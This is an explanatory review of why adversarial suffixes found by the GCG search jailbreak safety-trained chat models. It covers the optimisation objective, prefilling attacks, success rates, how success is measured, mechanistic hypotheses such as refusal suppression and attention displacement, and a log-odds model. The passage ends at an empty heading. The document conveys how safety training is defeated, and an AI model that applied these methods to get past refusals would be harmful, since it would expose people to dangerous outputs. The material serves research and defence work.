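# Do adversarial suffixes make language models put text prediction ahead of safety?

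## How refusal is trained and what an adversarial suffix is

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually gibberish to a human reader, that makes a safety-trained chat model answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. An attacker finds the string by automated search and pastes it after the request, which stays in plain words. Suffixes are one kind of jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a model past its safety training. Other kinds use role-play, persuasion or translation into a rare language. Most research on suffixes starts from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023).

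Nobody designs the string, so the reason it works isn't known in advance. One proposal, the competing-objectives hypothesis, is that the suffix makes the model's early training to continue text plausibly conflict with its later training to refuse. Whether this is right depends on how each kind of training changes the probabilities of possible responses, and on where in the network a suffix can act.

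### From predicting text to refusing

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out:

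$$\Pr(\text{text})=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\Pr(w_k\mid w_{<k})$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the text, $w_k$ is the token at position $k$, and $w_{<k}$ is all the tokens before it. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights to maximize this probability across an enormous corpus. This is the language-modelling objective, and it does not measure whether an answer is good. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that the resulting "base model" may answer a question, but may just as well repeat it or invent more questions.

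Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their method for addressing this became standard. Contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is still next-token prediction, but on better-chosen text. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards responses that the reward model scored highly. The model lost some ability on ordinary language tasks during this last step. To recover it, the team mixed in updates that raised the likelihood of pretraining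 text, so in that version text prediction and the reward model's scores shaped the same weights at the same time.

Many developers now train models without the reward model. They use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains. Safety pairs are simple to build. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model answers each harmful prompt several times, and a prompt yields a pair when one answer is a refusal (chosen) and another is unsafe (rejected). Training on the pair raises the probability of the refusal relative to the unsafe answer, and in practice the safety objective consists of thousands of these adjustments.

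*Olmo 3* (2025) documents a model family with an open training pipeline, which lets outsiders check what each stage contributes. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference optimisation then raised the figure, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.9%. On a second benchmark, the figure was 35.4% for the base model, 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 9.8% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, therefore produced nearly all of the improvement, and the later stages reversed a little of it. Safety data made up a small part of the fine-tuning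 examples. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the 2.1 million examples.

Lin and colleagues measured how much tuning changes a base model's behaviour. They let a tuned model write a response, then checked at every position how the untuned version ranked the token that the tuned one had picked. Over 1,000 instructions, the base version of Llama 2 ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens on which the two models differed most were mainly stylistic, along with refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". The difference was largest at the start of a response and shrank as it went on. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports similar or smaller shifts in newer models (78.9% of positions unchanged after one training method, 95.1% after reinforcement learning),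 though those models were trained for reasoning, not safety.

Lin and colleagues used a general mix of instructions, so their figures provide little direct evidence about harmful requests. Still, the figures suggest that once a response has begun in a given way, the tuned model continues it much as the base model would. Later work on "shallow alignment" explores that idea.

Refusals have also changed. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI's account of training GPT-5, describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for safe partial help. A model trained this way may decline by redirecting the user, without saying "I'm sorry".

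### One prompt through the network

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and adds a suffix. Chat software wraps that text in the same template that developers used during fine-tuning, with fixed markers, called chat template tokens, that show where the user's message ends and the model's response begins. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) shows that adding one space to the end of the template can be enough to get past a model's refusals. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) divides what the network processes into the request, the suffix, the chat template tokens and the response, in that order.

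The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running internal state that the network keeps at each position. A transformer has a stack of layers, and every layer adds two things to that state. A feed-forward block computes its addition from the state at that position alone. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and nothing else in the network does. In simplified form, one attention head adds to the state at position $i$ the sum

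$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{i,j}\,x_j\,W$$

where $x_j$ is the current state at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix that picks out what to copy, and $a_{i,j}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights at each position add up to one. Within a single head, then, whatever share goes to the suffix is a share that the request does not get.

After the last layer, the network converts the state at the final chat template token into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to choose the first token of the response, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

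Much of the argument about suffixes depends on the condition $j\le i$ under the sum, which lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. As *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains, a suffix placed after a request therefore cannot change the states that the network formed while processing the request. Those states are exactly the same at every layer with or without the suffix. If the network has encoded "this is a request for fraud" at the request's own tokens, that encoding is still there after the attacker adds the string. The suffix can change only its own states and what the later positions read, and those later positions are the chat template tokens and the response. If the suffix "disguises" the request, it must do so through these changes.

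The template tokens are a likely place to look. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of whether a conversation is harmful are concentrated at the tokens that open the model's turn, in model families including Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. Much of the work on the refusal direction also measures at the end of the prompt. This is a direction in the model's internal state whose strength controls refusal. The one-way flow of information should hold well beyond these open models, since *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this design as standard in GPT, Gemini and Claude. It also notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

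### The GCG objective

Anyone who controls the response as well as the prompt has an easier attack available, called prefilling: write the first words of the response for the model, something like "Sure, here is", and let it carry on. This often works. A user typing into a chat window usually cannot do it, and GCG in effect looks for a suffix that gets the model to produce the affirmative opening by itself. Zou and colleagues define a loss, a number that the search tries to make small:

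$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\right)$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the whole input of $n$ tokens: request, suffix and template. The starred term is the target, an affirmative opening $H$ tokens long, which would occupy positions $n+1$ to $n+H$. The letter $p$ stands for the probability that the model gives to that opening after that input, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The negative logarithm turns a high probability into a low loss. An opening with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.001 a loss of about 6.9. The optimisation problem is then

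$$\min_{x_{\mathcal{I}}\in\{1,\dots,V\}^{|\mathcal{I}|}}\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of positions that the suffix occupies, $|\mathcal{I}|$ is their number and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Only the suffix may change. GCG searches by swapping suffix tokens one at a time, using gradients to shortlist promising replacements and keeping the one that gives the lowest loss.

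Zou and colleagues target an affirmative opening instead of a complete harmful answer because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a target written for one request would not work for others. They also had the opening restate the request, because a suffix that amounted to "never mind, tell me a joke" could make a bare "Sure" more likely without producing anything harmful. They relied on the intuition that a model in a state where the affirmative opening is the most likely continuation will probably go on to comply.

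The formula has no term for safety or refusal. A suffix could lower the loss by weakening whatever computation produces refusals, by drawing attention away from the request, or by resembling the kind of text that usually precedes "Sure, here is". The search selects strings only by their loss, however they lower it. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues collected failures in which the response starts with an agreement to help but ends in a refusal. The objective explains why the search kept a given string, but finding out what the string does inside the network takes separate experiments.

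### Universality and transfer

Any answer has to fit two properties of suffixes. The first is universality, which means that one suffix works on many requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It succeeded on 98% of them with the chat model Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes can be universal even when they are optimised for a single request. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 such suffixes for the small model Gemma 2 2B and measured each one's success rate over 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This is evidence against the idea that a suffix works through the content of one particular request. The answer also has to explain why some suffixes work on many more instructions than others.

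In this report, transfer means only that a suffix found on one model works on another. The idea is older than chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short strings that worked across different inputs and models, and those for GPT-2 were also nonsensical. Zou and colleagues tested suffixes built on open models against commercial ones. Their best single suffix succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 34.5% with GPT-4. Asking in plain words for a response that starts with "Sure, here's" succeeded on 5.7% and 13.1%, so the suffix had an effect beyond that of openly requesting the same opening. On Claude 2, however, the success rate was 2.1%, even when a request counted as a success if any one of several suffixes worked.

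The evidence for transfer between models is weaker than the evidence for universality. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) found no consistent transfer to models trained by preference optimisation, and none even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. Zou and colleagues had suggested that their high success rates on GPT models might be due to Vicuna having been trained on ChatGPT's outputs. An explanation of suffixes therefore has to account for why one suffix works on many requests to the same model, but it need not predict that suffixes work on every model.

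### How researchers count a success

All these percentages are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt at the harmful task as an answer, using human judgement where needed. Most studies automate this decision.

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The list in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) still uses keyword matching as its primary metric, on about 215,000 responses. The method can mistake a reply that apologises and then complies for a refusal, and it can count a reply as a success when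 it is incoherent or declines in unlisted words. Other studies train a classifier to recognise harmful compliance, or give a general-purpose language model written criteria for grading the response.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, applied one method of each kind to the same attacks on the same 50 requests. These are their rates for GCG, with the rates for the bare requests alongside:

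| Model | Input | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | request only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | with GCG suffix | 34% | 4% | 18% |
| Vicuna 7B | request only | 30% | 4% | 24% |
| | with GCG suffix | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen3 8B | request only | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| | with GCG suffix | 74% | 24% | 28% |

In the Vicuna rows, the suffix raises the success rate by 60 percentage points under keyword matching but by 10 under the model judge, which is five extra answers on 50 requests. Researchers who studied the mechanism using Vicuna and keyword matching could spend much of their effort explaining responses that were never harmful, or that the model would have given without the suffix.

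Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the attack success rate was 93.3% when measured by refusal phrases and 62.6% when judged by GPT-4o. On the much larger GPT-OSS-20B, the judged rate was 4.0%, and phrase matching was useless because the model's visible reasoning rarely contained a stock refusal. The search budget in these runs was modest, so the low rate may reflect a weak search as well as a robust model.

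Graders that judge the substance of a response agree with humans more often, but not always. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on 400 responses, some from GCG attacks. The best grader agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successful.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each request 100 times with no attack, and their model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of success rates are invalid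 for such reasons. Differences within one study that uses the same judge and number of attempts throughout are much safer to interpret than differences between studies.

A model can stop refusing without giving a useful harmful answer. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) shows that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. Keyword matching detects only the missing refusal, so a theory of why models stop refusing can fit such data well without explaining why they go on to comply.

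## The competing-objectives hypothesis and its rivals

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offered an explanation of both why a model fails to refuse and why it gives a harmful answer instead. The paper appeared in July, shortly before the one that introduced GCG. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but a user can write a prompt that makes them conflict. The model must then either do what safety training discouraged or give a response that the rest of its training made very unlikely. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives.

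One of their examples asks the model to begin with a cheerful, harmless-looking phrase and then respond to a harmful request. They argue that the model writes the phrase because the instruction to do so is harmless in itself and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. The model then answers the request because pretraining text hardly ever moves from such a phrase to a refusal. Another example forbids apologies and the words models usually use to refuse. Following that instruction makes the model less likely to begin a refusal, and once it has begun some other response, language modelling favours continuing it over abruptly switching to a refusal.

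Wei and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective and doubt that larger models will fix it. They cite the method of Ouyang and colleagues, which mixes text prediction into reinforcement learning and penalises the model for drifting too far from its earlier version. Training therefore trades safety off against text prediction. This is a fair description of training, but the trade-off is an average over a great many examples, so it doesn't show that any particular jailbreak works by exploiting it.

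The same paper proposes a second cause, mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand some inputs that it was never trained to refuse. The standard example is Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 learned Base64 in pretraining, but its safety training data probably contained no harmful requests encoded that way. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read such requests, so the weakness came with GPT-4's added ability. Under this hypothesis, the input never triggers a refusal, so no stronger tendency has to override one.

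### From hand-written prompts to optimised suffixes

Wei and colleagues tested readable, mostly human-written prompts on commercial models whose weights they couldn't inspect, and they describe the support for their hypotheses as indirect. They also contrast jailbreaks with older adversarial examples because jailbreaks tend to be interpretable, which GCG suffixes are not.

Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues (2023), in *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks*, applied the competing-objectives explanation to GCG. They wrote that the GCG string contaminates the context and "effectively prioritizes the language modeling objective over the safety training objective". They also apply mismatched generalisation to GCG, since safety data contain nothing that looks like these strings. The survey reports no experiment that would separate the two explanations.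 Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, assign GCG to a separate class, lack of adversarial robustness. In this class, safety training covers the kind of request but too sparsely, so small changes to the input can flip the response. They also count prefilling as mismatched generalisation, although Wei and colleagues treat an affirmative opening as a standard example of competing objectives. Authors evidently assign these labels by judgement, so a label alone is weak evidence of why an attack works.

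Zou and colleagues cite *Jailbroken* as one source for the idea of aiming for an affirmative opening. Successful suffixes tend to produce such openings, but this is not independent evidence for the competing-objectives hypothesis, because Zou and colleagues built the search around a phenomenon that the hypothesis was meant to explain.

### What it means to prioritise an objective

The objectives are formulas that developers used to adjust the network's weights during training. The weights stay fixed while the trained network answers, and it converts its input into probabilities without optimising anything or comparing goals. When Wei and colleagues write that the pretraining objective "heavily penalizes refusing" after a cheerful phrase, the penalty they describe was applied during training.

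Training leaves a set of tendencies in a model's weights. On a given prompt, some of them raise the score of "Sure" and others raise the score of "I'm sorry". A model puts text prediction ahead of safety only in the sense that the tendencies it learned from predicting text outweigh, on that prompt, the ones it learned from safety training. This is a causal claim, and it is testable in principle, because changing one kind of training while keeping the prompt the same should shift the balance. Formal models express the balance as log-odds.

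The competing-objectives hypothesis risks being trivially true if it means only that something outweighed the model's training to refuse, because that describes every successful jailbreak. To be informative, the hypothesis has to specify which tendency grew stronger or weaker, and where in the network or the response this happened.

It is also hard to attribute a tendency to one kind of training. "Sure, here is" is more typical of a chat assistant than of web text, and Lin and colleagues found that the tokens tuning changes most are largely stylistic ones like these. So instruction training probably explains much of the affirmative opening, while text prediction is a more plausible explanation for what comes after it.

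### Three readings of the hypothesis

The forced-opening reading is the simplest. It holds that the suffix matters only because it makes an affirmative opening likely, and that once the model has written that opening, it continues the text as it ordinarily would. This is the intuition behind the GCG objective. Peláez-González and colleagues report a related hypothesis from earlier work, that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a safety-trained model and one without that training would complete a half-written answer in much the same way.

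On the competing-components reading, some parts of the network promote continuation, others promote refusal, and a jailbreak strengthens the parts that promote continuation. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for such parts among the attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their jailbreak moved a phrase that invites continuation from inside the user's message to just after it, which makes it much like prefilling. They found the heads that mattered most to the change in output, then switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if switching it off raised the attack success rate, and a continuation head if switching it off lowered the rate. In Llama 2, the success rate on one benchmark was 16.0%. Multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut it to 4.4%, and doing the same to three continuation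 heads raised it to 64.2%.

These interventions show that particular heads push in opposite directions. A control with randomly chosen heads supports this. Steering with the identified heads cut the success rate on another benchmark from 26% to 11%, while steering with random heads cut it only to 24%. However, the test does not fully justify the name "continuation head". Removing a head might lower the success rate because the head promotes continuation in general, or because it carries the content of the request to the response, which any model needs in order to answer. Deng and colleagues leave adversarial suffixes to future work, so applying this interpretation to suffixes is still an extrapolation.

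On the base-reversion reading, the suffix cancels the effects of later training, and the model behaves like its pretrained base. This is the most literal sense in which a model could put text prediction first. It is also the easiest reading to get wrong, because base models often don't answer at all, and the Olmo 3 base model gave unsafe answers to fewer than half of harmful requests. If a suffix only restored the base model, its success rate should not exceed the base model's rate of unsafe answers by much, and its failures should look like a base model's failures. A milder version avoids this problem by supposing that the suffix removes the effects of safety training but leaves instruction following intact. But the resulting model is then not really the base model, and the reading becomes hard to distinguish from plain suppression of refusal.

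The readings are also compatible. Continuation heads might produce the affirmative opening, after which a tuned model might well write much as its base model would.

### The rival explanations

Mismatched generalisation must be adjusted to explain suffixes. A Base64 prompt hides the request, whereas a suffix changes neither the request's plain wording nor the network's states at the request's tokens. The combination of plain request and gibberish must therefore lie outside the safety data. But this doesn't explain why most gibberish fails. Ben-Tov and colleagues used random suffixes as an example of failure, and GCG has to search for suffixes that work. The robustness account of Peláez-González and colleagues explains this better, since it needs only some weak spots near the request and a search that finds them. Shayegani and colleagues mention a similar idea from image recognition, that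 networks rely on patterns which predict well but are brittle and meaningless to humans.

Another rival hypothesis is that the suffixes directly suppress the refusal signal. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured the refusal direction as the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The suffixes that carried over to other requests or models were mainly those that pushed the state strongly in the opposite direction. Suppressing refusal doesn't require any change in the model's tendency to continue text. When refusal becomes less likely, other responses become more likely, and an assistant trained to be helpful will often help.

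Suppression can affect a model's recognition of harm or its ability to refuse, which are separate processes. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress certain attention heads in early layers while heads in the middle layers still register harm. Switching off a few of the early heads was enough to produce jailbreak-like behaviour on requests that the model normally refuses. In this form of suppression, the model answers even though it still registers the request as harmful. If a suffix made the request look harmless throughout the network, the signals from both groups of heads would fall. Deng and colleagues found that the safety heads they identified mainly served to recognise harm in Llama 2 but to carry out the refusal in Qwen2.5.

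Ben-Tov and colleagues propose displacement, in which the suffix crowds out the request. At the last chat template token, GCG suffixes supply more than 1.5 times as much of the information attention brings in as other kinds of added text do, and the request's share shrinks to almost nothing in some layers. If the request hardly reaches the place where the response starts, little is left there to trigger a refusal. Displacement would then be one way to cause suppression, as Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest. The model still goes on to answer the request, probably because later response tokens can read it directly.

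Finally, a suffix could be an instruction or a style cue that only the model can read. Wei and colleagues noted that a demand for short words makes a professionally worded refusal unlikely, and a gibberish string might have the same effect. Two comparisons cast doubt on a simple version of this explanation. Zou and colleagues' best suffix did far better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than a plain request to start with "Sure, here's". Ben-Tov and colleagues found that neither formatting directives nor forceful written orders to cooperate dominated the template tokens as much as GCG suffixes did. A very strong hidden instruction would still fit both results. This explanation is also fairly close to the original hypothesis, because if the suffix works as an instruction, then instruction following outweighs safety, which is one of the conflicts Wei and colleagues described. It competes only with the narrower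 claim that text prediction outweighs safety.

Forced opening is compatible with nearly all of these rivals, because it describes what a suffix achieves and they describe how. Suppression, displacement or a hidden instruction could each produce the affirmative opening. Forced opening excludes only a further effect of the suffix after the opening. Competing components and suppression conflict when each is taken as the full explanation, because continuation gets stronger while refusal is unchanged under the first, and refusal gets weaker under the second. Base reversion overlaps with mismatched generalisation, since a model given input that its safety training doesn't cover falls back on what else it has learned. Wei and colleagues, however, include instruction following in what it falls back on.

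### What each explanation predicts

The entries below are inferences from each explanation taken alone. The papers rarely spell them out, and a mixture of causes would blur them.

| Explanation | Prefilling | Pretrained base model | Internal signals of harm and refusal | Models that generate no text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening | Replaces the suffix; using both gains nothing | Suffix makes the opening likelier but has no trained refusal to get past | Harm signal can stay; refusal loses at the first tokens | No opening to force, so any success needs another cause |
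| Competing components | Adds to the suffix if both strengthen continuation | Continuation parts already unopposed, so little change | Both stay; activity that favours continuation rises | No such contest |
| Base reversion | With a suffix, the tuned model continues as the base would | Complies about as often without the suffix as the tuned model does with it | Signals from safety training fade; harm recognition from pretraining can stay | No refusal training to undo |
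| Mismatched generalisation | Works separately, because safety data contain few half-written harmful answers | No safety training to evade | Both weak or absent on unfamiliar input | Classifiers also fail on unfamiliar input |
| Suppression of refusal | Suffix helps further by weakening later refusals | Little trained refusal to suppress | Refusal falls; harm may or may not | Fails only if the label depends on a similar signal |
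| Displacement of the request | Suffix helps further if the request stays displaced | Request displaced here too, even a harmless one | Intact at the request, weak at the template tokens | Labels can flip if the model reads them off after the suffix |
| Hidden instruction or style cue | Little gain from an order about the opening; more from a lasting style | Weak as an instruction, possibly effective as a style | Same pattern as for a readable instruction with the same effect | Little effect without instruction training |

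Prefilling offers the cleanest test of whether suffixes work by forcing an affirmative opening, and the result goes against the simple version of that explanation. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote an affirmative opening into the response themselves and compared GCG suffixes with a meaningless row of exclamation marks. Many of the GCG suffixes still raised the success rate, so they must have been doing something besides producing the opening. The result does not identify what else they did, because it is consistent with several rows of the table.

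Tests on base models are harder to interpret. A low rate of harmful answers may only mean that the model did not treat the prompt as a request, so experiments need harmless requests of the same form for comparison. Internal signals are better for distinguishing suppression from competition between components, provided that researchers measure harm, refusal and continuation separately. A single direction computed from harmful and harmless prompts can mix harm with refusal.

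There is some evidence that GCG also works against models that generate no text. Developers can put a small yes-or-no classifier in front of a chat model to catch harmful prompts, and *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that such classifiers can be vulnerable to GCG too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) ran GCG against the Pythia family of models on labelling tasks, including spam, film reviews and word length. On spam and film reviews, extra compute generally helped the attacker less against larger models, while on word length, model size made hardly any difference. The word-length task involves no harmful request or refusal, so an attack on it cannot exploit a conflict between text prediction and safety. General fragility can therefore explain why a search finds strings that change a network's output, but not why a chat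 model that has failed to refuse then writes a fluent and detailed harmful answer. Ordinary continuation, together with instruction following, remains the obvious candidate explanation for that.

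## Formal models of language modelling against safety

If a jailbreak is a contest between text prediction and safety training, it helps to know how much each contributes to a response. For a model trained with a reward, its preference for complying over refusing can be split mathematically into a part inherited from the earlier model and a part added by the reward. A suffix can change either part, but only one of these changes is competition in the strict sense.

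### From reward training to log-odds

Reinforcement learning on a reward model normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the model that training began with. Write $\pi_0$ for that earlier model, the base model, and $\pi$ for the trained one. For a prompt $x$, training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

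where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$. The sum multiplied by $\beta$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_0$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

To find the maximum, write the reward as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and move it inside the logarithm. The whole expression becomes

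$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^\star(y\mid x)},\qquad \pi^\star(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^\star$ add up to one. What remains to minimise is another KL divergence, so the best choice is $\pi=\pi^\star$. The trained probability of a response is proportional to its base probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

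Now take one compliant response $y_c$ and one refusal $y_r$, and divide their probabilities. The constant $Z(x)$ cancels, and taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi(y_r\mid x)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}}_{\text{base term}}+\underbrace{\frac{r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)}{\beta}}_{\text{reward term}}$$

The left side is the log-odds of compliance over refusal. Zero means the two are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The base term stands for language modelling and the reward term for safety.

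Those labels are only approximate. In practice the penalty usually ties the model to a version that has already had supervised fine-tuning, so the base term may reflect some refusal training. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) explains that any tuned model has an implied reward, equal to $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the base probability, plus a constant for each prompt. The pretrained model can therefore be used as the base instead, but then the equation holds by definition, whatever caused the jailbreak. The reward term also includes everything that later training changed, so it combines a push towards refusing with a push towards following instructions.

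Tan and colleagues also prove that in a large sample of text from a trained model, the average base log-probability and the average reward divided by $\beta$ add up to nearly a constant, so a sample with more of one has less of the other. This trade-off resembles competing objectives, but it describes variation among the outputs of one fixed model, not how adding a suffix changes the log-odds.

### Two ways to reach the same success rate

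Suppose that for some harmful request the base term is +2 and the reward term is −6. The total log-odds of complying is −4. A log-odds of $L$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$, so the model complies about 2% of the time. The table adds two imaginary suffixes. The percentages cover only the two responses in the comparison and exclude replies that neither comply nor refuse, which base models often write.

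| Input | Base term | Reward term | Total | Base model complies | Trained model complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | +2 | −6 | −4 | 88% | 2% |
| With a suffix that raises the base term | +7 | −6 | +1 | 99.9% | 73% |
| With a suffix that weakens the reward term | +2 | −1 | +1 | 88% | 73% |

Someone who saw only the trained model's responses could not tell the two suffixes apart. When the base term rises to +7, the objectives compete, and a stronger tendency to continue the text outweighs safety training that pushes against compliance as hard as before. When the reward term shrinks to −1, text prediction favours compliance no more than it did without the suffix, but safety training has failed to carry over to the new input, which Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation. Suppression of the refusal signal would also appear as a smaller reward term, because the equation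 does not specify why that term shrank.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by giving the base model and the trained model the same prompt, with and without the suffix, and recording the log-probabilities of the same two responses. If the cause is competition, the base model's log-odds should rise by about as much as the trained model's. If the cause is a failure to generalise, the base model's log-odds should hardly move, while the difference between the models shrinks. Success rates are a poor substitute for log-probabilities because a rise from 88% to 99.9% in the base model looks small, although the odds have risen about 136-fold. The chat template may also be missing from the base model's training data, so its response to the full prompt can be odd for reasons unrelated to the suffix.

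Strict competition does occur outside safety. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Each training pair contained a correct route and an incorrect one. Afterwards, the model's implied reward favoured the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, which means training had made correct routes more probable relative to incorrect ones. The trained model still generated no correct routes, because the base model had given them a very low probability.

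Halving $\beta$ in the example doubles the reward term to −12 and cuts the rate of compliance with the bare request from 2% to about 0.005%. The rate never reaches zero, because a finite reward can only multiply a positive base probability by a positive factor. The proofs that jailbreaks must exist build on this kind of leftover probability.

### How far a short string can move the base term

A pretrained model has had no safety training, so a string that changes its output must work through text prediction alone. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested how large such changes can be in Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B. They took short passages from Wikipedia, picked a target next token for each, and searched for a string of at most ten tokens that would make the target the most likely next token. They used GCG to search for the longer strings.

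They found a suitable string more than 97% of the time when the target was the passage's true next token, and at least 85% of the time when it was one of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest. When they picked targets evenly from the whole ranking, the search succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon-7B. Among those successes, unlikely targets needed about as many added tokens as likely ones. Adding four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely, which is probably a bigger change than the move from +2 to +7 in the example.

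So a short optimised string can change the base term a lot, and strict competition is at least feasible. The experiment doesn't show that suffixes on chat models work this way. Its targets were single tokens, whereas an affirmative opening is several tokens long. Bhargava and colleagues also put their strings before the passage, where they could alter the network's states at every token in it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't alter the states at the request's tokens.

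Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on how far added tokens can change the output of a single attention layer. If the layer's output for the original text alone has a part pointing away from the desired output that is larger than $k\gamma$ at any position, no string of $k$ added tokens can produce the desired output. Here $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights, the original text and the maximum size of the added tokens' vectors. The limit rises in proportion to $k$, so longer strings can do more to outweigh the original text, which resembles the displacement that Ben-Tov and colleagues measured. However, the theorem covers one layer in isolation, and a chat model has dozens.

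### The implicit reward gap

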